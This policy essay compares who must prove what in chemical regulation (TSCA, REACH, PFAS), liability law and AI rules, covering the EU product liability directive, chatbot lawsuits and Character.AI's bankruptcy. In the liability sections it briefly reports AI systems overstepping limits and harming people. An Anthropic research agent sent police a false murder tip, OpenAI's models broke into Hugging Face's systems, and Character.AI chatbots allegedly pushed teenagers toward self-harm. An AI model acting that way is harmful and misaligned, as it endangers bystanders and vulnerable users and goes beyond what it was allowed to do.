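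The court also changed how the EPA should count delayed harm. Economists often discount future benefits, giving them less weight the later they arrive. The agency had discounted each life from the date of exposure, and Smith said it should use the date of injury. At 3% a year, preventing a death thirty years after exposure then counts as saving about 0.4 of a life. Smith had a good point about consistency, since the agency also discounted costs. But the method makes it harder to justify acting against harms that take decades to appear.

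After the ruling, the 1989 rule banned only new uses of asbestos, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. The agency stopped trying to ban chemicals under the act, which people long considered a "dead letter", according to Rothschild (2024). GAO told Congress that EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals between 1976 and 2009.

### What Congress changed in 2016

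In June 2016 Congress passed the act's first major reform. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade body, helped to negotiate it and celebrates the result in *Third Anniversary of the 2016 Amendments to TSCA* (2019).

The EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical before production starts. If it finds that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. If it finds that the chemical poses or may pose such a risk, or that it has too little information to tell, it must impose restrictions, which can include a ban until the company supplies more data.

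For existing chemicals, Congress removed the words "least burdensome" and let the EPA order the tests it needs without first showing a risk. The agency ignores costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, then considers them when it chooses how to respond. It must keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way, each of which can take three and a half years. If one in ten of the original 62,000 chemicals needed an evaluation, finishing them at that minimum pace would take more than 1,000 years.

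The EPA still has the burden of persuasion for existing chemicals, and it can lose. In 2020 it found that methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, posed an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses it examined. In 2024 it banned 40 of those 53 uses and set strict limits for the others. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out both the rule and the finding of risk, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*. The court objected, among other things, that the EPA had judged the chemical as a whole instead of use by use. It also objected, according to Jones (2026) in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, that the EPA had assumed without enough evidence that workers would not wear protective equipment.

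The EPA had weakened its case before the hearing by telling the court that it would no longer defend two of its positions (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). When the regulator has the burden of persuasion, a new government can let a rule fail by declining to argue for it.

Courts can also find that the EPA has done too little. In May 2026 a different appeals court sent back the agency's rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because it had not dealt adequately with exposure through rubbish, waste water and sewage sludge, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists a challenge to a newer asbestos rule, again in the Fifth Circuit, among the cases then awaiting a decision.

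The law may change again. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes an EPA proposal that would let the agency leave some uses and exposures out of its evaluations. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate in August 2026 not to weaken the act.

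### The European answer

The EU regulates chemicals under REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), whose first principle is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards and safe use. This applies to old chemicals as well as new ones. Companies had until 2010 to register the old chemicals they sold in the largest amounts and some of the most hazardous ones, and until 2018 to register those they sold in the smallest amounts.

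The duties grow at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. At one tonne, a company must report, for example, whether the chemical breaks down easily and whether it poisons algae. At ten tonnes it must add a full safety assessment, and the higher bands can require long animal studies, including studies of effects on unborn young. Companies may use existing data or computer models where these are good enough.

When a company registers a chemical, the agency checks that the file is complete but does not approve the chemical. It later examines some files in depth, and the company can sell the chemical in the meantime. The company has to produce evidence, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone that the chemical is safe.

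Authorisation is much stricter. The EU lists substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer, and for some of them sets a date after which nobody may use them without permission. To get permission, a company must show that it can adequately control the risk. If scientists cannot identify a safe level of exposure, the company must instead show that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists.

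Restriction puts the burden back on the authorities. The agency or a member state has to show that a chemical poses an unacceptable risk before the EU can limit or ban it.

| Stage | Who must produce evidence | Who loses if the evidence of safety is inconclusive | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, existing chemicals, 1976 | Regulator | Regulator | Sale |
| US, new chemicals, 1976 | Company, but only data it already has | Regulator, unless it acts in time | Sale after 90 days |
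| US, existing chemicals, since 2016 | Regulator, which can order tests | Regulator | Sale |
| US, new chemicals, since 2016 | Company, if the regulator asks for more | Company | No sale before a finding |
| EU registration | Company | Nobody, because there is no ruling on safety | No sale without a file |
| EU authorisation | Company | Company | No use after a set date, unless the company applied in time |
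| EU restriction | Authorities | Authorities | Sale |

### How well REACH has worked

REACH has produced far more data than the American law. By the 2018 deadline, more than 13,000 companies had registered about 21,500 substances in nearly 90,000 files.

In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the files it examined in depth. It chose files it suspected had gaps, so the rate for all files was probably lower. A German government review of files for high-volume chemicals found about a third clearly deficient.

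Simple arithmetic helps to explain this. Suppose proper tests cost a company c, the agency examines a share q of all files, and a company caught with a bad file pays F. Skipping the tests saves money unless

F > c ÷ q

The agency originally had to examine only 5% of files, a minimum that the EU later raised to 20%. To deter a company from skipping the tests, the penalty would have to be more than twenty times their cost if 5% of files were checked, and more than five times if 20% were. But when a file failed a check, the agency usually ordered the company to supply the missing data, so the company paid roughly what it would have paid anyway. Many companies still did honest work because they cared about their reputation or feared lawsuits. A rule that makes data a condition of sale should let the regulator suspend the sale if the data turn out to be bad.

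The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, calculated in 2022 that the EU typically took about a decade to control a harmful chemical. REACH made companies supply the data, but the authorities still had to analyse it and make the case for a restriction.

Companies have also replaced one harmful chemical with another. In 2020 the EU restricted bisphenol A in till receipts. Many paper makers switched to bisphenol S, a close relative, and in 2023 the EU added that to its list of substances of very high concern too. Judge Smith's worry about substitutes was reasonable, but that doesn't mean the first chemical should stay on sale. A regulator can restrict a whole family of chemicals at once, which also means it doesn't have to prove the same case again for each member.

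The European Commission has been planning to revise REACH since 2020, but it missed its target of proposing a new version by the end of 2025. The deal described in the European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026) simplified rules on cosmetics, fertilisers and labels, but it was not the planned revision. *Updated REACH Restrictions Roadmap brings Regulatory Clarity for PVC in Europe* (Szombathy, 2026) reports that the Commission has meanwhile updated its list of planned restrictions, replacing a broad entry for PVC plastic and its additives with specific groups of substances.

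### Forever chemicals

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that companies use in non-stick pans, raincoats and food packaging. People call them "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down in nature. Some also stay in the body for years. PFOA is one of the best-studied. Once all exposure stops, the amount in a person's blood halves roughly every three years, so about a tenth would remain after ten years.

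In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen (2026) recounts how scientists at the chemical company DuPont noticed around 1961 that low doses of PFAS, known as forever chemicals, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company later found evidence linking them to birth defects and prostate cancer, but kept it secret. Public research took decades to catch up, and by then PFAS were in drinking water and in nearly everyone's blood.

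American law did require companies to report evidence of a substantial risk. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the EPA's claims that it had withheld such evidence, including a 1981 finding that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. DuPont did not admit liability. The case shows that a duty to report evidence of risk is hard to enforce when the regulator doesn't know the evidence exists. A duty to run standard tests is easier to enforce because the regulator knows which results to expect.

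The EPA also discovered that PFAS in a pesticide had come from plastic containers that a company called Inhance had treated with fluorine. It tried to stop Inhance from making PFAS this way by using its power over any "significant new use" of a chemical. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that a use is not new merely because the agency had been unaware of it, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Appeals Court Holds EPA Exceeded Authority Under Section 5 of TSCA*. A law that treats new uses more strictly should therefore make companies declare existing uses by a fixed date.

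The EPA did better in court under a pollution cleanup law that covers substances that "may present substantial danger". Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* reports that the court let the agency list two PFAS as hazardous despite uncertainty about the costs. The words "may present" probably helped the EPA, although the listing also requires less of companies than the rules on asbestos and methylene chloride did, because it doesn't ban anything.

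### Who chooses the assumptions

Toxicologists usually give animals large doses and then need an assumption to estimate what much smaller doses do to people. Under a linear no-threshold model, the extra risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero. Under a threshold model, doses below a certain level do no harm.

The choice between a linear model and a threshold model can decide a case by itself. Regulators commonly assume that a sievert of radiation, a large dose, raises a person's chance of dying from cancer by about five percentage points. If ten million people each receive an extra thousandth of a sievert, the linear model predicts 500 deaths, while a model with a threshold at a tenth of a sievert predicts none.

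No ordinary study could show which is right. About two million of those people will die of cancer anyway. If researchers compared the whole group with ten million similar people who had no extra exposure, luck alone would typically make the number of cancer deaths differ by about 1,800.

An assumption about how harm varies with dose is, in effect, a presumption. Under a linear model, industry has to show that small doses are safe, while under a threshold model, critics have to show that they are harmful. The assumption can also determine who gets permission under REACH, because a company faces a different test if scientists cannot find a safe level. Even if a legislator gave AI developers the burden of persuasion, regulators could still approve nearly everything if whoever writes the technical guidance chose assumptions that favor them.

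By the early 1980s, American agencies openly disagreed about such choices and produced very different estimates of risk from the same studies. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council published a report, known as the Red Book, that set out four steps for assessing a risk. Officials identify the hazard, estimate how the harm changes with dose, measure how much people are exposed, and combine these into an estimate of the risk. The committee wanted officials to keep this work separate from deciding what to do, so that policy goals would not shape the science and nobody could present a policy choice as a scientific finding.

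The Red Book helped people see where they disagreed, but it could not settle the disagreements. The campaigner Ralph Nader thought ever more refined calculation would become a permanent excuse for delay. That is a real danger when an agency has to finish its calculation before it can act, but a smaller one when the product stays off the market until the calculation is done, because the company then wants it finished.

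Bogen describes two recent attempts by senior officials to change the assumptions. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model and adopt fixed limits within eighteen months, as part of a plan to quadruple nuclear power. The order said the linear model lacked a sound scientific basis but, according to Bogen, cited no evidence. In 2021 the commission had rejected petitions to abandon the model. More recently, the EPA's deputy administrator told staff to stop using the agency's central programme for assessing how dangerous chemicals are, and gave the work to the offices that write policy.

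There is a serious case for re-examining the linear model, because nobody has proved that it holds at very low doses. If it exaggerates the danger, it makes nuclear power more expensive and may keep dirtier power stations running. But an order that gives scientists the answer before they review the evidence defeats the purpose of a review. The EPA's change also removes the separation that the Red Book recommended.

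AI evaluators have to make similar assumptions, for instance about how much more a skilled criminal could get out of a model than the testers did, or whether a small update leaves earlier results valid. Bogen warns that when a developer argues that a model is fit for release, outsiders often can't tell how much the conclusion depended on the choice of test. A law could require the regulator to publish its assumptions in advance and let either side rebut them with evidence.

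### What could carry over to AI

REACH requires more data as sales grow, and there is a good statistical reason to do the same for AI. Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most ten serious failures a day from any chatbot. If people use a chatbot 10,000 times a day, its developer needs to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 tests without a serious failure. At 100 million uses a day, the rate has to be below one in ten million, which takes about 30 million such tests. The developer could collect most of that evidence by monitoring real use at each level of usage before expanding to the next.

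The number of users is a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, though, because one user may be enough. GAO noted similarly that some chemicals deserve tests even if companies make little of them, because they are very toxic. An AI rule would need a second trigger based on what a model can do. Current AI laws mostly use the size of the model or the company. A popular AI product can also gain millions of users in weeks, much faster than a chemical company can build factories, so a developer would have to file the data for the next level before reaching it.

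Requiring data before sale could work better for frontier AI than it has for chemicals, because the regulator would have a few dozen files to read instead of 90,000. It could examine every file, making q 100%, and then a penalty only slightly larger than the cost of the tests would make skipping them unprofitable.

For products already in use, Europe's staged deadlines are the better approach. They avoid both the American mistake of leaving 62,000 chemicals alone and a sudden ban on things people rely on. For AI, the most widely used models would face the first deadlines. Some older models that people have downloaded may have no company left to supply the data.

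Bogen's comparison with forever chemicals is strongest for delayed and diffuse harms, such as those from a system that always ranks certain job applicants slightly lower. AI companies also hold much of the evidence, as DuPont did. The comparison is weaker on persistence, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers. However, switching it off won't teach people the skills they failed to learn while using it.

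Bogen concedes that AI differs from chemicals and radiation in several ways. The number of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation doesn't change, whereas the number of AI models keeps growing and a minor adjustment can change how safe a model is. Under REACH, companies that sell the same substance can share one set of tests, but no two developers' models are the same. Toxicologists also have standard test methods that laboratories in many countries accept, while AI evaluators mostly lack such methods.

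Bogen's other concession is about free expression. Generative models produce text and images, so limits on releasing them can restrict what people say and read. Restricting a solvent doesn't raise this problem. In the United States, an AI developer might challenge limits on release as restrictions on speech. Depending on how the courts classified those limits, the government could then have to justify them under a much stricter test than the one the asbestos ban failed.

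## Consider proof after harm: liability and presumptions

Approval and registration make a company produce evidence before it sells a product. Liability law lets the company sell first, then makes it pay if an injured person proves that the product hurt them. The government doesn't have to predict the harm, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But the incentive works only if people with good claims can usually win, and AI makes that harder.

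### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a delivery robot hits a cyclist. The cyclist could bring any of the three kinds of claim that Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe. Under fault-based liability, she must prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused her injury. Under product liability, she must prove that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. Under strict liability in its full form, she only has to prove that the robot injured her.

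Carelessness is hard to prove because few people agree on what careful AI development looks like. Following common practice isn't always a defence in the United States. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court could hold an AI developer to voluntary safety standards in the same way. But the cyclist would still have to name the missing precaution, and experts may not know which one would have worked.

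One accident doesn't prove a defect, since even a good system sometimes fails. If a robot injures a woman it failed to detect in unfamiliar light, the company can argue that any robot would have failed to detect her, because vision systems often do worse in such light. She might then have to show that a better design was available, which could mean building one.

When a robot injures someone, causation is hard to prove partly because so many companies are involved. One may have collected the training data, another labelled it, a third trained the model and a fourth built the robot. If the system keeps learning, the version that caused the injury may no longer exist. A broken leg is at least easy to prove, but a pupil who reasons slightly less well after years of chatbot use would struggle to prove even the damage.

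### One case in six

Let R be the risk among people exposed to a product, divided by the risk among similar people who were not. The share of cases among the exposed that the product caused is

(R − 1) ÷ R

If exposure raises the risk by 20%, R is 1.2 and the share is one in six, as in the earlier hiring example. A claimant relying on statistics alone can pass a "more likely than not" test only if R is above 2. Some American courts apply this as a rule. In 1995 a federal appeals court required families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk.

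In the table's hypothetical, a product has 10 million users, 100,000 of whom would have become depressed even without it. Each case of depression costs $50,000, and everyone who becomes depressed sues.

| Increase in risk | Cases among users | Cases the product caused | Chance it caused a given case | Real harm | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120,000 | 20,000 | 17% | $1 billion | Nothing |
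| 90% | 190,000 | 90,000 | 47% | $4.5 billion | Nothing |
| 110% | 210,000 | 110,000 | 52% | $5.5 billion | $10.5 billion |

The company pays either nothing or almost twice the harm it did. A court could instead award each claimant a share of her loss equal to the chance that the product caused it. At a 20% increase, 120,000 people would each get a sixth of $50,000, and the company would pay exactly $1 billion. But most of the money would go to people the product never hurt, and those it did hurt would get a sixth of their losses.

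Someone would also have to measure the 20% increase. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% takes a study with about 43,000 people in each group, which no single claimant could pay for. The formula may also understate the product's role, because it counts only extra cases and misses any that the product brought on earlier or made worse.

### Market-share liability and the DES cases

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic oestrogen called DES to prevent miscarriage, although a large trial found in 1953 that it didn't work. In 1971 doctors in Boston described eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, but none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had.

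The daughters of women who took DES while pregnant could show that the drug had probably caused their cancer, but often not which company had made it. Some 200 companies had sold DES, and after twenty years few families or pharmacies had records. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that a daughter could sue companies that had together sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. New York's highest court went further in 1989 and made companies pay according to their share of the national market even if they could prove they had not made the pills.

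Over many cases, a company with 30% of the market pays for about 30% of the harm, which is roughly what it caused. Courts have seldom extended the idea to other products, though Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a version of it in 2005 against makers of lead paint pigment.

Market-share liability could help someone who lost their savings to a fraudster using a cloned voice, if any of five AI models could have produced the voice. But DES pills all had the same formula, while AI models differ in their safeguards, so a careful developer would pay for the harm done by careless ones. The method also does nothing for the depressed users in the table, because it settles which company is responsible only once everyone accepts that the product caused the harm. The DES daughters could show that the drug caused their cancer only because that cancer was so rare without it.

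### Strict liability and evidence in the defendant's hands

Someone who keeps a tiger must usually pay for any injuries it causes, even if the cage was well built. Courts and legislatures have applied this kind of strict liability to activities that stay dangerous even when people are careful. For AI, it would spare the claimant from arguing about what a careful developer would have done and leave that question to the developer, who knows most about it.

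Strict liability would also change whether the developer in the earlier example releases its model. That developer paid for only a tenth of the damage, so it would release at any chance of danger below 80%. If it had to pay for all of it, its threshold would be 29%, the same as society's. But strict liability removes only the need to prove fault or a defect. Claimants must still prove causation, so a company whose product raised everyone's risk by 20% could go on paying nothing.

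Courts can also require the defendant to explain an accident when the defendant holds the evidence. In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour hit a man as he walked past a warehouse. He couldn't say what had gone wrong inside. The judges decided that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless, so the owner had to explain what had happened.

### The European directive

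The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies the same reasoning to software. It replaces a 1985 law on defective products and covers AI systems, apps and cloud services, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, corrected in May 2026). Older products stay under the 1985 law, and courts may have to decide how large an update must be to make an old AI model a new product.

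The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in a form she can understand. The judge must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. The company can ask for her evidence too. The court must then draw these conclusions unless the company disproves them:

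| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence when ordered | Defect |
| The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule, such as one in the EU AI Act, meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
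| The claimant faces excessive difficulty, for instance because the technology is so complex, but shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

If the robot broke a rule about cameras, the cyclist would not need to explain how its software works. The company could rebut the presumption of causation by showing, for example, that the camera detected her and she was hurt because her own brakes failed.

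The last row may help claimants more in some countries than in others. German judges normally have to be convinced that a claim is true, so requiring only that it is "likely" lowers the standard considerably, but Irish courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not. The directive doesn't specify how strong a rebuttal must be. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on these presumptions.

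A claim based only on a 20% increase in risk would probably fail even with these presumptions. If the claimant established a defect and depression was a typical harm from that defect, the court would presume causation. But the company could respond with her own statistics, which would imply a five-in-six chance that the company was not responsible.

A company can also escape liability by proving that, given the scientific knowledge of the time, nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is objective, so a company can't rely on having chosen not to look. The test also covers the whole period in which the company controls the product, for instance through updates. A chatbot maker would therefore have to keep up with new research for as long as it runs the service. It may lose this defence two years after launch if new research has made the defect discoverable by then.

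### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so the person who lost a job interview because of a biased model could not claim. Hugging Face could not claim after OpenAI's models broke into its systems either, because only natural persons can. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's approach, which leaves customers to bear any losses its AI agent causes.

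Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if a personal injury did not appear within the first ten. Ten years would have been too short for nearly all the DES daughters, while 25 would have been enough for most.

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five, including Spain, with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Several other countries will probably be late. A directive does not normally bind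 private companies until it is written into national law, so claimants in those countries may have to use the older rules.

National laws will also differ. Finland won't let companies argue that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will, except for products of genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden have drafted a version of the "excessive difficulty" test that is easier to meet, and Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this.

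In 2022 the Commission had proposed a second law, for claims based on fault. A Council of the European Union text describes it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for damage caused by AI systems. It could have helped people whose losses fall outside the product directive, such as the rejected job applicant. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it, which left the applicant's problem unsolved. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to try again.

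### The American debate over strict liability

Strict liability gained support in the United States in autumn 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes one in which an Anthropic research agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. If police had arrested someone because of it, that person would not have had to prove under strict liability that Anthropic was careless. Since the tip caused no damage, nobody had a claim.

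That is a weakness if near misses are the best warning of a catastrophe. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm that could easily have been far worse. If an incident did $10 million of damage and had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion, a court could add $100 million for the risk. But someone would have to estimate that probability, and juries would have little evidence to base an estimate on.

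Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open models, which anyone may download and which often earn their developers little. Suppose a free model would be worth $4 billion to its users and $50 million to its developer if safe, but would do $10 billion of damage if dangerous. A developer liable for all the damage would withhold the model if the chance of danger were above 0.5%, although society would gain from its release, on average, at any chance below 29%. Supporters of strict liability can reply that a model nobody can recall deserves extra caution, but such caution would not explain a gap this large. Legislators could narrow the gap by subsidising useful open models, or by making people who modify a model responsible for their changes, as the European directive does in some cases.

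Kahn also warns that AI companies might move into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for a law firm's misuse of its model has a reason to stop selling to law firms and offer legal services itself, where it can control how people use the model. This seems more likely if the developer carries all the liability than if it shares liability with whoever decided how to use the model.

Insurance could make strict liability work better, because an insurer can refuse to cover a reckless company or charge it more. But insurers need to know how likely the damage is. Covering $10 billion of damage costs an average of $100 million if the chance is 1% and $2 billion if it is 20%, and experts disagree by at least that much about some AI risks. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

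Congress has not settled any of this. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects in them. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a Senate Democrat's framework on catastrophic risks and a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

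### Lawsuits over chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company and Google. One of their defenses was that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this at that early stage. She also allowed product liability claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas the chatbot expressed.

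The case never reached a jury because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with several others. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the plaintiffs in these suits accused the platform of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. A settlement can be the best result for a family, but it leaves no ruling on whether the product was defective or caused the death, so the next family has to argue both questions from the beginning. Other private suits against Character.AI were still open in early December 2026, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

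Families who sue over chatbot harm may have a transcript, which people who breathed leaded exhaust never had. If a chatbot encouraged a particular person to harm himself, the court can read what it said instead of relying on an average for all users. Companies can still dispute causation. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI replied that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury can weigh that answer against the rest of the transcript. A transcript would be much less useful to someone whose chatbot made her slightly lonelier over five years without ever saying anything shocking.

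### When the company can't pay

Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, only partly because of lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on the news site 404 Media, reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mostly because of computing costs. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that an investment firm's new subsidiary bid just over $32 million for the app, its AI models and the brand, and that Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. A court hearing on the sales was due on 7 and 8 December.

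About 2.1 million of the American accounts belonged to minors, according to the state attorneys general who oppose the sale. If one in 1,000 of those minors had suffered an injury worth $500,000, the total harm would be about $1 billion. Even if the injured children received all the money from both bids, each would get about five cents for every dollar of harm. In practice they would also have to share the money with other creditors and the lawyers, and even a perfect burden of proof would not increase the amount available.

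The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Buyers usually insist on this because few would pay for a business that came with unlimited lawsuits. People with old claims must then seek compensation from the sale proceeds, and someone whose injury becomes apparent in ten years may have nobody left to sue. The sale excludes under-18 accounts, which protects children's privacy, but a court should make sure that somebody preserves the chat logs injured children would need as evidence.

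The families who settled in January had also sued Google, which can pay. Later claimants may not have a defendant that can. The European directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for people injured by insolvent companies but does not require them to. American asbestos companies had to fund trusts for future victims when they went bankrupt. The best-known trust, set up by Johns-Manville, has paid between 5% and 10% of the value of each claim since 1995.

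Limited assets also weaken the incentive to be careful. Strict liability brought the earlier developer's threshold down to 29%. If the developer had only $1 billion in assets apart from the model, it could lose no more than that, and its threshold would return to 80%. A legislator can require insurance or a deposit before release, so that there is money to cover damage and the company pays for the risk in advance. At a 5% chance of danger, insuring fully against $10 billion of damage would cost at least $500 million.

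Nuclear power shows the limits of liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and the law caps their total liability, now at roughly $16 billion. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability does not limit the damage. American operators therefore also need a licence before running a reactor.

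## Read who must prove what in today's AI rules

AI laws rarely contain the phrase "burden of proof", so a reader has to infer the burden from the verbs. If a developer "shall publish" something, it has only a burden of production. If an official may act "upon finding" a danger, the official has the burden of persuasion. If a company may do something only after it "demonstrates" a fact, the company has that burden. Words such as "reasonable", "adequate" or "substantiated" set the standard of proof, often vaguely. A reader can usually find the default outcome in the deadlines, by checking what the company may do if one passes and nobody has acted.

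What someone has to prove also matters. A regulator can prove that a developer missed a filing date much more easily than it can prove that the developer's model is dangerous, though the burden is on the regulator in both cases.

### California and New York

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill barred release if the risk was unreasonable. It also required developers to be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year.

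This only looks like a duty to prove safety, because the developer would have judged its own evidence and no official would have checked it before release. An attorney general who disagreed would have had to persuade a court that the developer had broken the law. An earlier version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. In August 2024 legislators changed this to "reasonable care", the usual test for negligence. A developer that took reasonable care would have complied even if its model turned out to be dangerous.

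In his veto message, Newsom gave two main reasons besides the lack of empirical evidence. He thought a law for only the largest models might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. Both objections concern which models the bill covered, not who had to prove what. The first is fair, but it supports a broader bill at least as well as a veto. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

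A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

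SB 53 does not require anyone to prove that a model is safe. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only for violations such as making a false statement, failing to file a report or a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A developer could publish a framework that tolerates a large risk, follow it and comply with the law. The law shifts the burden of persuasion most clearly when it protects employees who work on safety. If one of them shows that reporting a danger more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

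Anthropic supported SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that laws written before anyone understood the risks might have created pointless duties and missed the main dangers, while disclosure would produce the evidence for more precise laws later. By June 2026 the company thought the disclosure stage was over. Quartz (2026) quotes its call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI".

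New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The amended law imposes mostly a burden of production, and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than SB 53's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

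### The European presumption

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do harm across the EU. It presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure.

The company, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ calculations on a training run that goes badly, and the model performs far below the leading ones. The company could submit its benchmark results as evidence. If the Commission is not convinced, the model keeps its classification. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, the extra duties apply while it considers the arguments.

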